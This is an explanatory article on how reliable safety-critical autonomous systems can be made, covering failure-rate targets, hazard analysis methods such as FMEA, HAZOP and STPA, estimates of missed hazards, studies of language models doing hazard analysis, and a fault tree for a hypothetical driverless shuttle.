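# How reliable safety-critical autonomous systems can be made, and whether hazard analysis can be complete

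## Faults, hazards and the failure rates that are demanded

A safety-critical system is a machine, or part of one, that can kill or injure people when it goes wrong. Examples include the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces, railway signals, the circuits that shut down a nuclear reactor and the software that steers a driverless car. Many of these systems are autonomous to some degree. They sense, decide and act without a person approving each step, so there may be nobody able to catch a mistake.

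Any safety-critical autonomous system raises three questions: whether it can be free of failures, whether anyone can know that it is or how far it falls short, and whether its designers can list in advance every sequence of events by which it could fail. In conversation, people tend to merge these into "is it safe?", which has no clear answer until its terms are defined.

### The vocabulary, applied to a shuttle

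A small, hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers through a town and must brake for people and obstacles. Its sensors (cameras and a laser scanner) monitor the road ahead. Two braking computers read the sensors, and either can apply the brakes on its own. Both computers run on the same power supply. The brakes engage only when a computer commands them to, so the shuttle cannot stop itself if it loses power. It has no equivalent of train brakes that clamp on when air pressure drops.

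Suppose that a solder joint in one of the computers has cracked. The crack is a fault, which is a defect in the system, and it may have no effect for years. If the joint opens on a hot day and the computer stops working, that event is a failure, because the computer no longer does what its designers require. The shuttle has not failed yet, since it still brakes using the other computer. A mistake in the braking program is also a fault, and it too may go years without causing a failure, or never cause one.

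A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A shuttle moving with no working brakes is in such a state. This causes no harm on an empty street, but if a pedestrian steps out, the result is an accident, the event in which the harm happens.

Official definitions of a hazard differ. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, a hazard is a "potential source of harm". Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this leaves both "potential" and "source" unexplained, and suggests a more usable definition, in which a hazard is a state that already contains most of the causes of an accident and needs only one or two more. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, a hazard has to come from malfunctioning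 behaviour. That excludes a vehicle that behaves dangerously with nothing broken, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, exists largely to cover such cases.

Even what counts as an accident depends on the rules used. Ladkin's example is an Airbus A340 that landed hard at Quito in November 2007, ran off the runway and was scrapped, with nobody hurt. US aviation rules count substantial damage to an aircraft as an accident. IEC 61508 has no term for an accident, only for a "hazardous event" that harms people, and by that definition no hazardous event occurred at Quito.

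Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A single pair of these values rarely describes all the risk of an activity. Ladkin gives the example of a regular cyclist, who is certain to get scratched sooner or later and also has a small chance of being killed. Analysts therefore usually list each unwanted event separately. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, follows a scheme that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, in which analysts identify what could go wrong, how often each event could happen, and what its consequences would be.

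IEC 61508 and most related standards define safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk. A safe system therefore still carries some risk, and the risk that remains after all the protective measures are in place is called the residual risk. It includes dangers that the designers know about and have accepted, as well as dangers that nobody has noticed. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, hold that developers of vehicles for public roads can reduce the residual risk but never remove it, because they cannot foresee every situation that a vehicle will meet. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, similarly hold that some of the circumstances that make an automated vehicle behave dangerously will inevitably still be unknown when it goes into service.

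### Random and systematic failures

The cracked joint and the programming mistake cause different kinds of failure. A random failure comes from wear or chance physical damage. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but if a manufacturer runs 10,000 identical relays for 1,000 hours each and counts five failures in those ten million hours, it can state a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Replacing the broken relay fixes the problem.

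A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the requirements, the design or the software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Replacing the computer with a new one that runs the same program won't fix it. If both of the shuttle's computers run that program, both will make the same mistake at the same time.

Software fails only systematically. It has no parts that wear out, and a program that starts from the same internal state and receives the same inputs at the same times will always do the same thing. Programs that draw random numbers, or whose parts compete for a processor, look like exceptions only because some of their inputs are hard to see. It can therefore seem odd to speak of the probability that a program fails, since a fault is either present or absent.

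The randomness in the program's failures comes from outside the program. Suppose a mistake in the shuttle's program makes one person's position overwrite another's when both step into the road within the same hundredth of a second, so that the shuttle brakes for only one of them. On the shuttle's usual route, this happens once in every 200,000 times it has to brake, and nobody can predict when. The program then has a probability of failing of 1 in 200,000 per demand, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is as real a probability as the relay's. But this probability depends on the route as well as the program, and it rises if the shuttle is sent past a school at closing time, even though the code is unchanged. The relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, such as heat and vibration, but engineers can usually reproduce those on a test bench, whereas it is harder to reproduce everything that pedestrians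 do.

Until the 1980s, Lundteigen recounts, the logic in industrial safety systems consisted of electromechanical relays, whose behaviour engineers could follow and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems, partly because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. The industry responded with IEC 61508, published in the late 1990s. Under this standard, designers calculate a failure probability for the hardware and follow prescribed working methods to guard against systematic faults. These methods become stricter as the possible consequences of failure become more serious. Aviation makes a similar division, so the very small failure figures in both fields come mainly from calculations about random failures.

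### Reliability is not safety

Reliability is the ability to do what the designers require, repeatedly. Safety is about avoiding harm, and a system can have either property without the other.

Koopman and Widen describe a driving automation system whose makers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. No component had failed and the system met its specification, but the behavior was illegal and dangerous, and it led to a recall. The fault was in the requirement, so making the system more reliable would only have made it roll through stop signs more often.

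Ladkin's example of the opposite case is a car engine that cuts out on starting. The car is unreliable, but it is standing still, so the failure hurts nobody. A wheel that comes off at speed is dangerous. Designers routinely use this difference by making a machine that cannot work properly fall back to a harmless state.

A system can fall back to a safe state only if one exists. An airliner at cruising height cannot just stop, whereas a road vehicle can. Robotaxis often stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle, but a vehicle stopped in the wrong place is an obstruction. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency services logged at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person, but they did delay crews on their way to people who needed help.

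### The numbers

The best-known target comes from aviation. US rules require that any catastrophic failure condition of an airliner be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on those rules, defines this as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. "Catastrophic" means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and "on the order of" allows up to a factor of three. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is, apart from a few narrowly defined exceptions.

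The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition has a rough origin, and it depends on an assumption about how many such conditions an aircraft has. According to the FAA, British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. It proved impractical to check the total across every possible hazard, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

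A thousand aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulate 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that fleet. A hundred such conditions would produce about nine catastrophes on average. The FAA does not present 10⁻⁹ as an accident rate it aims for or expects, and it credits the safety of aircraft in service to fail-safe design and engineering judgement together with the numbers.

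IEC 61508 grades individual safety functions, such as the shuttle's braking for obstacles, into four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Each level sets a failure limit, and the type of limit depends on how often the function is needed, according to the 2010 edition's limits as reproduced by Lundteigen. Functions that work continuously, or are needed at least once a year on average, have a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Functions needed less often, such as an emergency valve in a chemical plant, have a limit on the probability of failing when needed. The shuttle brakes many times a day, so the hourly limit would apply to its braking. Railway signalling has many functions at SIL 4, but some industries refuse to use the level because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate anything that reliable.

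The usual safety measure for nuclear power is the frequency of core damage, in which reactor fuel overheats enough to be damaged, whether or not radioactivity escapes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one such event in 10,000 reactor-years. Four hundred reactors exactly at this benchmark would together suffer core damage about once every 25 years.

Roads have no comparable target, only a record of actual deaths. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 toll at 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. The newest rate, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), is 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second, so the full-year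 2025 rate is the fairer baseline for now.

| Event | Figure | Unit | Approximate hourly rate | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition of an airliner | 10⁻⁹ or less | per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | Target, US guidance of 2024 |
| Dangerous failure of a SIL 4 function in frequent or continuous use | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | per hour | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Target, IEC 61508 (2010) |
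| Failure of a SIL 4 function that is rarely needed | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴ | per demand | depends on how often the need arises | Target, IEC 61508 (2010) |
| Damage to a reactor core | 10⁻⁴ | per reactor-year | 10⁻⁸ | US regulator's benchmark |
| Death on US roads | 1.10 (2025); 1.02 (first half of 2026) | per 100 million vehicle miles | 3 × 10⁻⁷, at an assumed 30 miles an hour | Official estimate of what happened |

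The figures in the hourly column are only partly comparable. The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ is some 300 times lower than the road figure, but it covers one failure condition among perhaps a hundred, whereas the road figure covers deaths from every cause, including drunk driving. The allowance for all hundred conditions together is 10⁻⁷ per hour, about three times lower than the road figure. The comparison is further limited because a single catastrophe in an airliner can kill everyone on board.

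The targets set how rare failure has to be, and none of them is zero. A billion hours is about 114,000 years for one machine, but a large fleet can accumulate that many hours fairly quickly. Ladkin reads IEC 61508 as assuming that zero risk is impossible, and the FAA's guidance assumes that single failures will happen.

### Why one answer does not settle the others

If the shuttle's braking program contained no faults, it would never fail through a fault of its own, but its makers might have no way to know that it was faultless. In ordinary operation, it would behave exactly like a program that fails when two people step out in the same hundredth of a second.

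We can find out how often a system fails by counting its failures, if we have enough experience of it in stable conditions. The system doesn't have to be perfect, and we don't need a complete list of the ways it can fail. NHTSA can state the death rate on American roads to three significant figures, although nobody has ever listed all the ways people die there. We can't yet do the same for a new system because we lack that experience.

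A complete list of failure sequences would not prevent the failures on it. A shuttle's brake pads would still wear even if the list included worn brake pads. Its designers also could not tell from the list whether it was complete, because a team that had missed a sequence could run out of ideas just as a team that had found them all could. Even if the shuttle never failed in its whole life, that would not prove the list complete, since an overlooked sequence may never have occurred.

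## Hazard analysis: how the search works and how much it misses

Hazard analysis is an organised search for hazards, their causes and their consequences. Engineers start it before the system is built and repeat it as the design changes. Most of it happens in meetings, where people who know the system ask a fixed set of questions about each item in a description of it and write the answers in a table.

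*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that more than a hundred techniques exist. However, analysts use only a few of them regularly. The techniques differ in what the team takes as an item (a part, a function or a command) and in what it asks about each one. These choices affect which hazards the team is likely to find. The hypothetical shuttle illustrates this effect, with its two braking computers, one shared power supply and brakes that engage only on command.

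### Part by part: FMEA

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's parts and the ways each part could fail. For each failure mode, it works out the likely causes and the effect on the whole system. It then scores the failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number". The team proposes remedies, starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

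If one of the shuttle's braking computers stops working, the other still brakes, so the main remedy in that row of the table is a warning that one has failed. The row for the power supply describes a more serious failure, because if the supply stops working, both computers stop and the brakes cannot engage. A team that fills in the table carefully can hardly miss this, because every part gets a row, including the power supply.

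The risk priority number helps the team prioritize its work, but it doesn't measure risk. A dead power supply might score 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 4 for detection, which multiply to 80. A camera lens that slowly fogs up might score 4, 5 and 4, which also multiply to 80, although only the dead supply leaves the shuttle without brakes.

An FMEA starts from a part failing, usually one part at a time. Suppose a plastic bag blows across the road and the shuttle, travelling at 20 miles an hour, brakes as hard as it can. A standing passenger falls and breaks a hip. Every part did what its designers intended, so no row in the table covers the accident.

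### Function by function: HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method used widely in chemical plants, starts from what the system should do. The team combines each function with a list of guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to produce deviations from the intended behaviour. It then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and notes any existing safeguards. The shuttle's function "brake in time for obstacles" gives rows like these:

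| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The brakes do not engage | The shuttle hits a pedestrian at full speed |
| More | The brakes engage harder than the situation requires | A standing passenger falls |
| Less | The brakes engage too gently | The shuttle stops beyond the obstacle |
| Early | The brakes engage long before the obstacle | A car behind runs into the shuttle |
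| Late | The brakes engage when the obstacle is already close | The shuttle hits it at reduced speed |
| Other than | The brakes engage on one side only | The shuttle swerves |

The "more" row leads the team to the passenger with the broken hip. The "no" row is less reliable than it looks, because the team has to think of the causes itself. If the team has only a description of functions, it might write "both computers fail at the same time" and dismiss this as very unlikely. The computers share a power supply, but the description doesn't include it, and perhaps nobody on the team remembers it.

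In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas compared the search in a HAZOP to a rule of thumb rather than an algorithm, and considered this one of the main reasons for omissions. *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018), a note by the consultancy Primatech, attributes omissions to the limits of the methods, how creatively people think in a long meeting, and how well a company staffs and checks the study.

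### Command by command: STPA

*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) points out that engineers developed FMEA and HAZOP when most systems were mechanical or electrical. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats safety as a matter of control. On this view, a wrong command from a person or a machine can cause an accident even if nothing breaks.

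The method is especially useful when people are part of the system. Suppose the shuttle company employs a remote assistant, who watches the camera pictures in a control room. When the shuttle has stopped for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, the assistant can tell it to release the brakes and drive on. An STPA of braking would go as follows.

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent. Here these are deaths and injuries among passengers and other road users.
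2. It lists the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the shuttle moving towards a person without room to stop.
3. It draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The assistant commands the computers and the computers command the brakes. The sensors report to the computers, and the video goes to the assistant.
4. It takes each command and looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because somebody gives it in the wrong situation, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. The assistant's "release" command is unsafe if a person is standing in front of the shuttle.
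5. It looks for causal scenarios, which explain how a sensible assistant could come to give that command. The video might arrive two seconds late, for instance. The assistant sees an empty road and presses the button, but a child has stepped out in the meantime. The computers obey, because the designers let the assistant overrule the sensors.

Nothing has broken in this scenario, so an FMEA team would not list it. A HAZOP team that examined only the braking function might never consider the control room.

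STPA can miss hazards too. For example, brake fluid that leaks onto a hot disc can catch fire. An FMEA team with a row for the brake line will ask what a leak leads to, and may well think of fire. An STPA team will probably record the leak as a reason why a brake command has no effect. It will find the fire hazard only if someone listed fire in step 2, and the team makes that list by thinking of possible hazards, much as a HAZOP team does. A good team can find any of these hazards with any of the methods, but each method makes some of them easier to find.

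Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a 2014 comparison in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA, so this is not neutral evidence. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for use on nuclear control systems, described practical experience with STPA as very positive but wanted more from independent users.

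### Complete with respect to what?

No method tells the team when to stop. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) required that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. Even this modest requirement is hard to meet with a table produced through discussion.

Ladkin (2016) proposed a way to meet it in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. Analysts should state an objective criterion of completeness, show that they have found every hazard it covers, and then ask what it leaves out. One possible criterion is a vocabulary. The analysts list the system's objects, their properties and the relations between them, then look for every hazard that they can express in those terms. An analysis that meets the criterion has relative completeness, which means that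 it covers every hazard that can be expressed in its own model of the system.

A very small vocabulary for the shuttle might contain four yes-or-no properties: whether the shuttle is moving, whether it has power, whether the brakes are on and whether a person is in its path. These give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Four are impossible, because the brakes cannot be on without power. Of the remaining 12, three are hazards. In two of them, the shuttle is moving without power, with or without a person ahead. In the third, it has power, its brakes are off and it is moving towards a person. Anyone can confirm that this list of hazards is complete by checking all 16 combinations.

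The same vocabulary has no terms for ice, distance or standing passengers, so analysts cannot use it to describe late braking or the broken hip, and checking all 16 combinations would not reveal the omission. Adding terms helps, but each yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations, which passes a billion at 30 properties, so analysts need software or shortcuts to check them.

As evidence that the approach works, Ladkin uses an example from one of Leveson's books. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson analysed it formally and found the book's hazard analysis incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method and found features that Jackson had also missed. This supports the idea that an explicit vocabulary exposes gaps. But it also shows that two careful analyses of a textbook example were incomplete, and Sanders's may be incomplete too.

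Drew Rae (2016), a safety researcher at Griffith University, replied that analysts can tell whether an analysis is complete in this sense only if they can build a causal model of the system that is complete for the properties they care about, and keep it accurate. A model of the shuttle that showed two independent computers but left out the power supply would still pass a completeness check based on that model. Keeping a model accurate is also hard because designs change. The worst case Rae had seen was a team that finished analysing the requirements document two years after the design was final.

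Rae also argued that the more effort engineers put into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world, and the more likely it is that the dangerous problems lie outside the model. Another participant, Paul Bennett, thought that completeness might be hard to prove mathematically, but that developers are obliged only to do their best with current techniques. Ladkin answered that, to his knowledge, neither critic had tried the method. He added that people had called formal methods impractical for thirty years, yet several firms were now delivering software demonstrably free of run-time errors. Martyn Thomas (2016) asked why anyone who believed they understood a system would describe it informally, when tools could check a formal description for errors and inconsistencies.

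Rae is right that a check against a vocabulary cannot reveal what the vocabulary has no terms for. Ladkin accepts this, since his procedure includes a step for looking outside the criterion. Rae's claim that a more analysable model is less realistic is weaker, because adding the shared power supply to the shuttle's model makes the analysis more useful and the model more realistic. The practical question that remains is whether perfecting the model leaves a team too little time to look beyond it. Rae wanted evidence that companies using such a technique build better systems, but neither side had any.

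### Checking the methods against real incidents

An overlooked hazard doesn't appear in the analysis, so measuring how much a method misses requires an outside list to compare it with. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, used 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. For each contributing factor, they judged whether analysts would have identified it if they had applied the methods to the whole plant beforehand. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, a method for analysing operators' errors and a checklist-like tree of management failings.

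They concluded that the methods would have caught 55 per cent of the contributing factors. The figure was 66 per cent for physical equipment, 49 per cent for human actions and 33 per cent for management and information. The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misjudgements of the state of the process. Management problems would mostly have appeared in general terms, without enough detail to point to the particular incident.

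Suokas and Pyy estimated what a team would have found, without anyone running the analyses. They already knew what had gone wrong, which may have made the factors look easier to foresee than they were. The sample could also bias the result the other way. If a plant has already dealt with the hazards its engineers foresaw, its remaining incidents will come disproportionately from the ones they didn't. The ranking of equipment above people and people above management is probably more reliable than the percentages.

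Suokas had earlier run real analyses for the 1985 dissertation, with separate analysts working on the same object in parallel. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises the results for HAZOP. Judged against what other methods found, HAZOP identified 89 per cent of the hazards it should in principle be able to find, but only 71 per cent of those in accident reports. Analysts using HAZOP agreed completely on the hazards in one of three experiments. When Suokas also counted the events and standing conditions that could lead to accidents, agreement fell as low as 50 per cent. Experience did not reliably help, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

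### Estimating what two teams both missed

A new system has no accident reports, but if two teams analyse it separately, the overlap between their lists gives some indication of how many hazards both have missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have tags.

Let N be the unknown number of hazards in the system. One team finds N₁ of them, the other finds N₂, and N₁₂ hazards are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the second team should find the same fraction of the first team's hazards as it does of all hazards:

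N₁₂ / N₁ = N₂ / N, and therefore N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual chance to try this because Britain's Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to compete to provide equipment carried on a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on the related safety tasks. Independent safety auditors then matched up the two hazard lists.

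At the end of the phase, the contractors had 40 and 41 hazards, of which 35 were the same. The estimate is therefore

N = 40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 46.9.

Together the contractors listed 40 + 41 − 35 = 46 different hazards, so the formula implies that both missed about one. Each found 85 to 88 per cent of the estimated total. Some of the omissions were mundane. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

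### Why the estimate can be far too low

The assumption that every hazard is equally easy to find is unrealistic. Both teams will find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and a made-up example shows how serious it can be.

Suppose a system has 94 hazards, and every competent team finds 34 of them and has a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the other 60. On average, each team will list 34 + 6 = 40 hazards. Two teams will share the 34 obvious ones and 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6 of the obscure ones, or 34.6 in all. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 34.6 ≈ 46, although the true number is 94. These lists would look almost exactly like those of the two defence contractors, so we cannot tell from the contractors' numbers alone whether they missed one hazard or nearly fifty.

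More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the first and second teams find a given hazard. The expected overlap is N times the average of p₁ × p₂ over all N hazards. The formula is accurate only if p₁ and p₂ are uncorrelated across hazards, so that the average of p₁ × p₂ equals the average of p₁ times the average of p₂. If hazards that are hard for one team to find are also hard for the other, the overlap is larger than the formula assumes and the estimate is too low. Shared training, checklists and standards all tend to create this correlation.

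The estimate can also come out too high. The auditors had made the same comparison halfway through the phase, with very different results:

| Comparison | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 67.5 |
| End of phase | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46.9 |

The highest figure includes hazards of some extra features that the customer later dropped. The contractors were also designing different equipment, and a hazard that exists in only one design cannot be on both lists, which reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate. Both teams had revised their lists by the end, with the first removing a net five hazards and the second adding eight. A different auditor did the final matching without seeing the earlier results, and matching takes judgement. One contractor had listed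 a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals where the other had written "human error". The estimate depends on whether the auditor counts these as one shared hazard, three or none.

Analysts must also rate the severity of each hazard they find. The contractors gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. They were one grade apart on seven, two grades apart on three and three grades apart on two, where one contractor rated the possible accident negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the discrepancies had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs. The comparison was still useful because the Ministry could tell the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed.

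### Comparing the methods in an experiment

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes) with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in late 2014. They divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group had two hours of training in a method and then two hours to apply it.

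The students were looking for software safety requirements, which state what the software must or must not do to keep the system safe. On the measure Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, STPA averaged 0.44, FMEA 0.33 and fault trees 0.23. STPA took the longest, averaging 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but the STPA groups still found the most requirements per minute.

The recall figures, including the 0.44 for STPA, are best read as each method's share of everything the students wrote down. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define recall as the number of requirements found with one method divided by the number found with all three, and the three averages add up to exactly 1. They would add up to more than 1 if any requirement found with two methods had been counted only once in the total. So either no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total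 counts duplicates. The STPA groups wrote down nearly twice as many requirements as the fault tree groups, but the figures don't show what fraction of the real requirements anyone found, so 0.44 doesn't mean that the STPA groups missed 56 per cent of them.

The experiment has other limits. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and they worked in groups, so there are only three results per method. Their task was to find software requirements. STPA's inventor designed it to handle software, so a test on pumps and valves might have come out differently.

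### Hazard analysis by language models

Checking every command for every way it could be unsafe is tedious, so it is an obvious job for a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that divides STPA between a model and ordinary code. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. For every unsafe control action, the code also creates a slot for a safety constraint to prevent it.

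On the shuttle, each of the two computers can apply or release the brakes, and the remote assistant can release them. That makes five pairs of controller and command. Each pair has four types of unsafe control action, which gives 20 slots, and the model cannot skip one by accident.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the program itself. It filled all 156 slots, and every unsafe control action had a linked hazard and a corresponding constraint, though Tetteh and colleagues say their code guarantees such links. They also ran models from five vendors on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4.

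The model draws the control structure that determines how many slots there are, so an analysis with 45 entries can have its links closed as fully as one with 183. If the model overlooks the remote assistant, the shuttle's table has 16 slots instead of 20, and all 16 can be full. The method thus produces relative completeness automatically, with the weakness that Rae described. A full table can also hide gaps. In eight slots, one vendor's model gave unusable answers, for example because they broke off early, and the code logged those slots as not applicable.

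A longer list is not necessarily better, since it may contain trivial or repeated entries. Tetteh and colleagues had no analysis by human experts to compare with, so their results don't show which model came closest to finding everything. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, had reviewers judge a model's output for a braking example from the *STPA Handbook*. The reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless and five wrong. They rated 49 of 50 causal scenarios correct and useful. These figures don't measure what the model left out. The handbook is also public, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) raises the problem that a model may have seen such examples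 in training.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an experiment in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in unassisted analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on automatic emergency braking and concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform human experts in a carefully designed process.

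How well language models seem to do at hazard analysis depends heavily on how researchers score their output. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and compared their HAZOP tables with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' table, but when Lee and colleagues checked whether the accident scenarios made sense, only 19 to 37 per cent were valid.

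### A test on 3,000 industrial cases

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with experts so far. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,000 cases from hazard analyses by certified engineers in the car industry. All the cases involve the same malfunction, in which the car's motor drives the wheels when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic vary.

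The models first had to describe the hazardous event and say who was at risk. They named the people at risk almost perfectly but did badly at reproducing the chain of events in its setting, with a best score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model scored this task, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample. The models typically got the malfunction and the collision right but left out circumstances such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers had described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance.

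Next, the models had to rate how often the situation arises, how badly people could get hurt and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. A table in the car industry's standard turns these ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the later safety work must be. The best model scored 0.261 for risk class on a measure called macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight and reaches 1 if every answer is right. A few simple rules, such as rating any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as most severe, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

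Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of cases they wrongly put in the lowest class from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. This error is dangerous because the lowest class requires no special safety measures.

The engineers' own ratings are open to dispute, although two reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of them before a third settled the rest. More importantly for completeness, the test gave the models the malfunction, so it measured how well they describe and rate a known problem, not whether they would have identified it.

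### People and models together

Most of these researchers expect engineers to review a model's output. Siddique argues that this could make the engineers worse at finding hazards. Someone who starts from a model's draft tends to think in its categories, spend most of the time checking its contents, and doubt any hazard it omits. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis. Siddique expects these effects to compound one another.

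Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer alone would find 60 and a model alone would find 50. If they work separately, and the chance that one finds a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other does, both will find the same 30, and together they will find 60 + 50 − 30 = 80. Now suppose the engineer reads the model's list first, and three of Siddique's effects each reduce the engineer's chance of finding any given hazard by a fifth. That chance falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.31. The engineer then finds about 15 of the 50 hazards the model missed, for a total of about 65.

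The reductions in this example are invented. Siddique's paper presents a theory without an experiment of its own, and its figure of 60 to 70 per cent of effort going into checking the draft is an estimate. The theory does draw on well-established research into how people defer to automated advice. It implies that engineers should finish their own analysis before they look at the model's, which is an easy precaution to take.

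Keeping the lists separate also allows a capture-recapture estimate, which isn't possible when one list grew out of the other. But a model that learned from the same textbooks and accident reports as the engineers will probably overlook some of the same hazards, and the estimate will again be too low.

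## Fault trees and redundancy: how a very small failure probability is calculated

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of events to prevent, and they have to show that each one is rare enough. A target of one event in a billion hours is too low to check by counting events, so they calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts and a fault tree that shows how the system depends on those parts.

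### Building the tree

The event at the top of a fault tree is called the top event. For the shuttle, it is "the shuttle does not brake when it must". To keep the tree small, we assume for now that the sensors have detected the obstacle and the brakes themselves work, so only the two computers and their power supply can fail.

The analyst works downwards, asking at each step what would directly cause the event above. The shuttle fails to brake only if computer A and computer B both give no command, so an AND gate joins those two events. Computer A gives no command if it has failed or has no power, so an OR gate joins those two causes. The same goes for computer B.

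- The shuttle does not brake when it must (AND)
  - Computer A gives no command (OR)
    - Computer A has failed: **A**
    - The power supply has failed: **P**
  - Computer B gives no command (OR)
    - Computer B has failed: **B**
    - The power supply has failed: **P**

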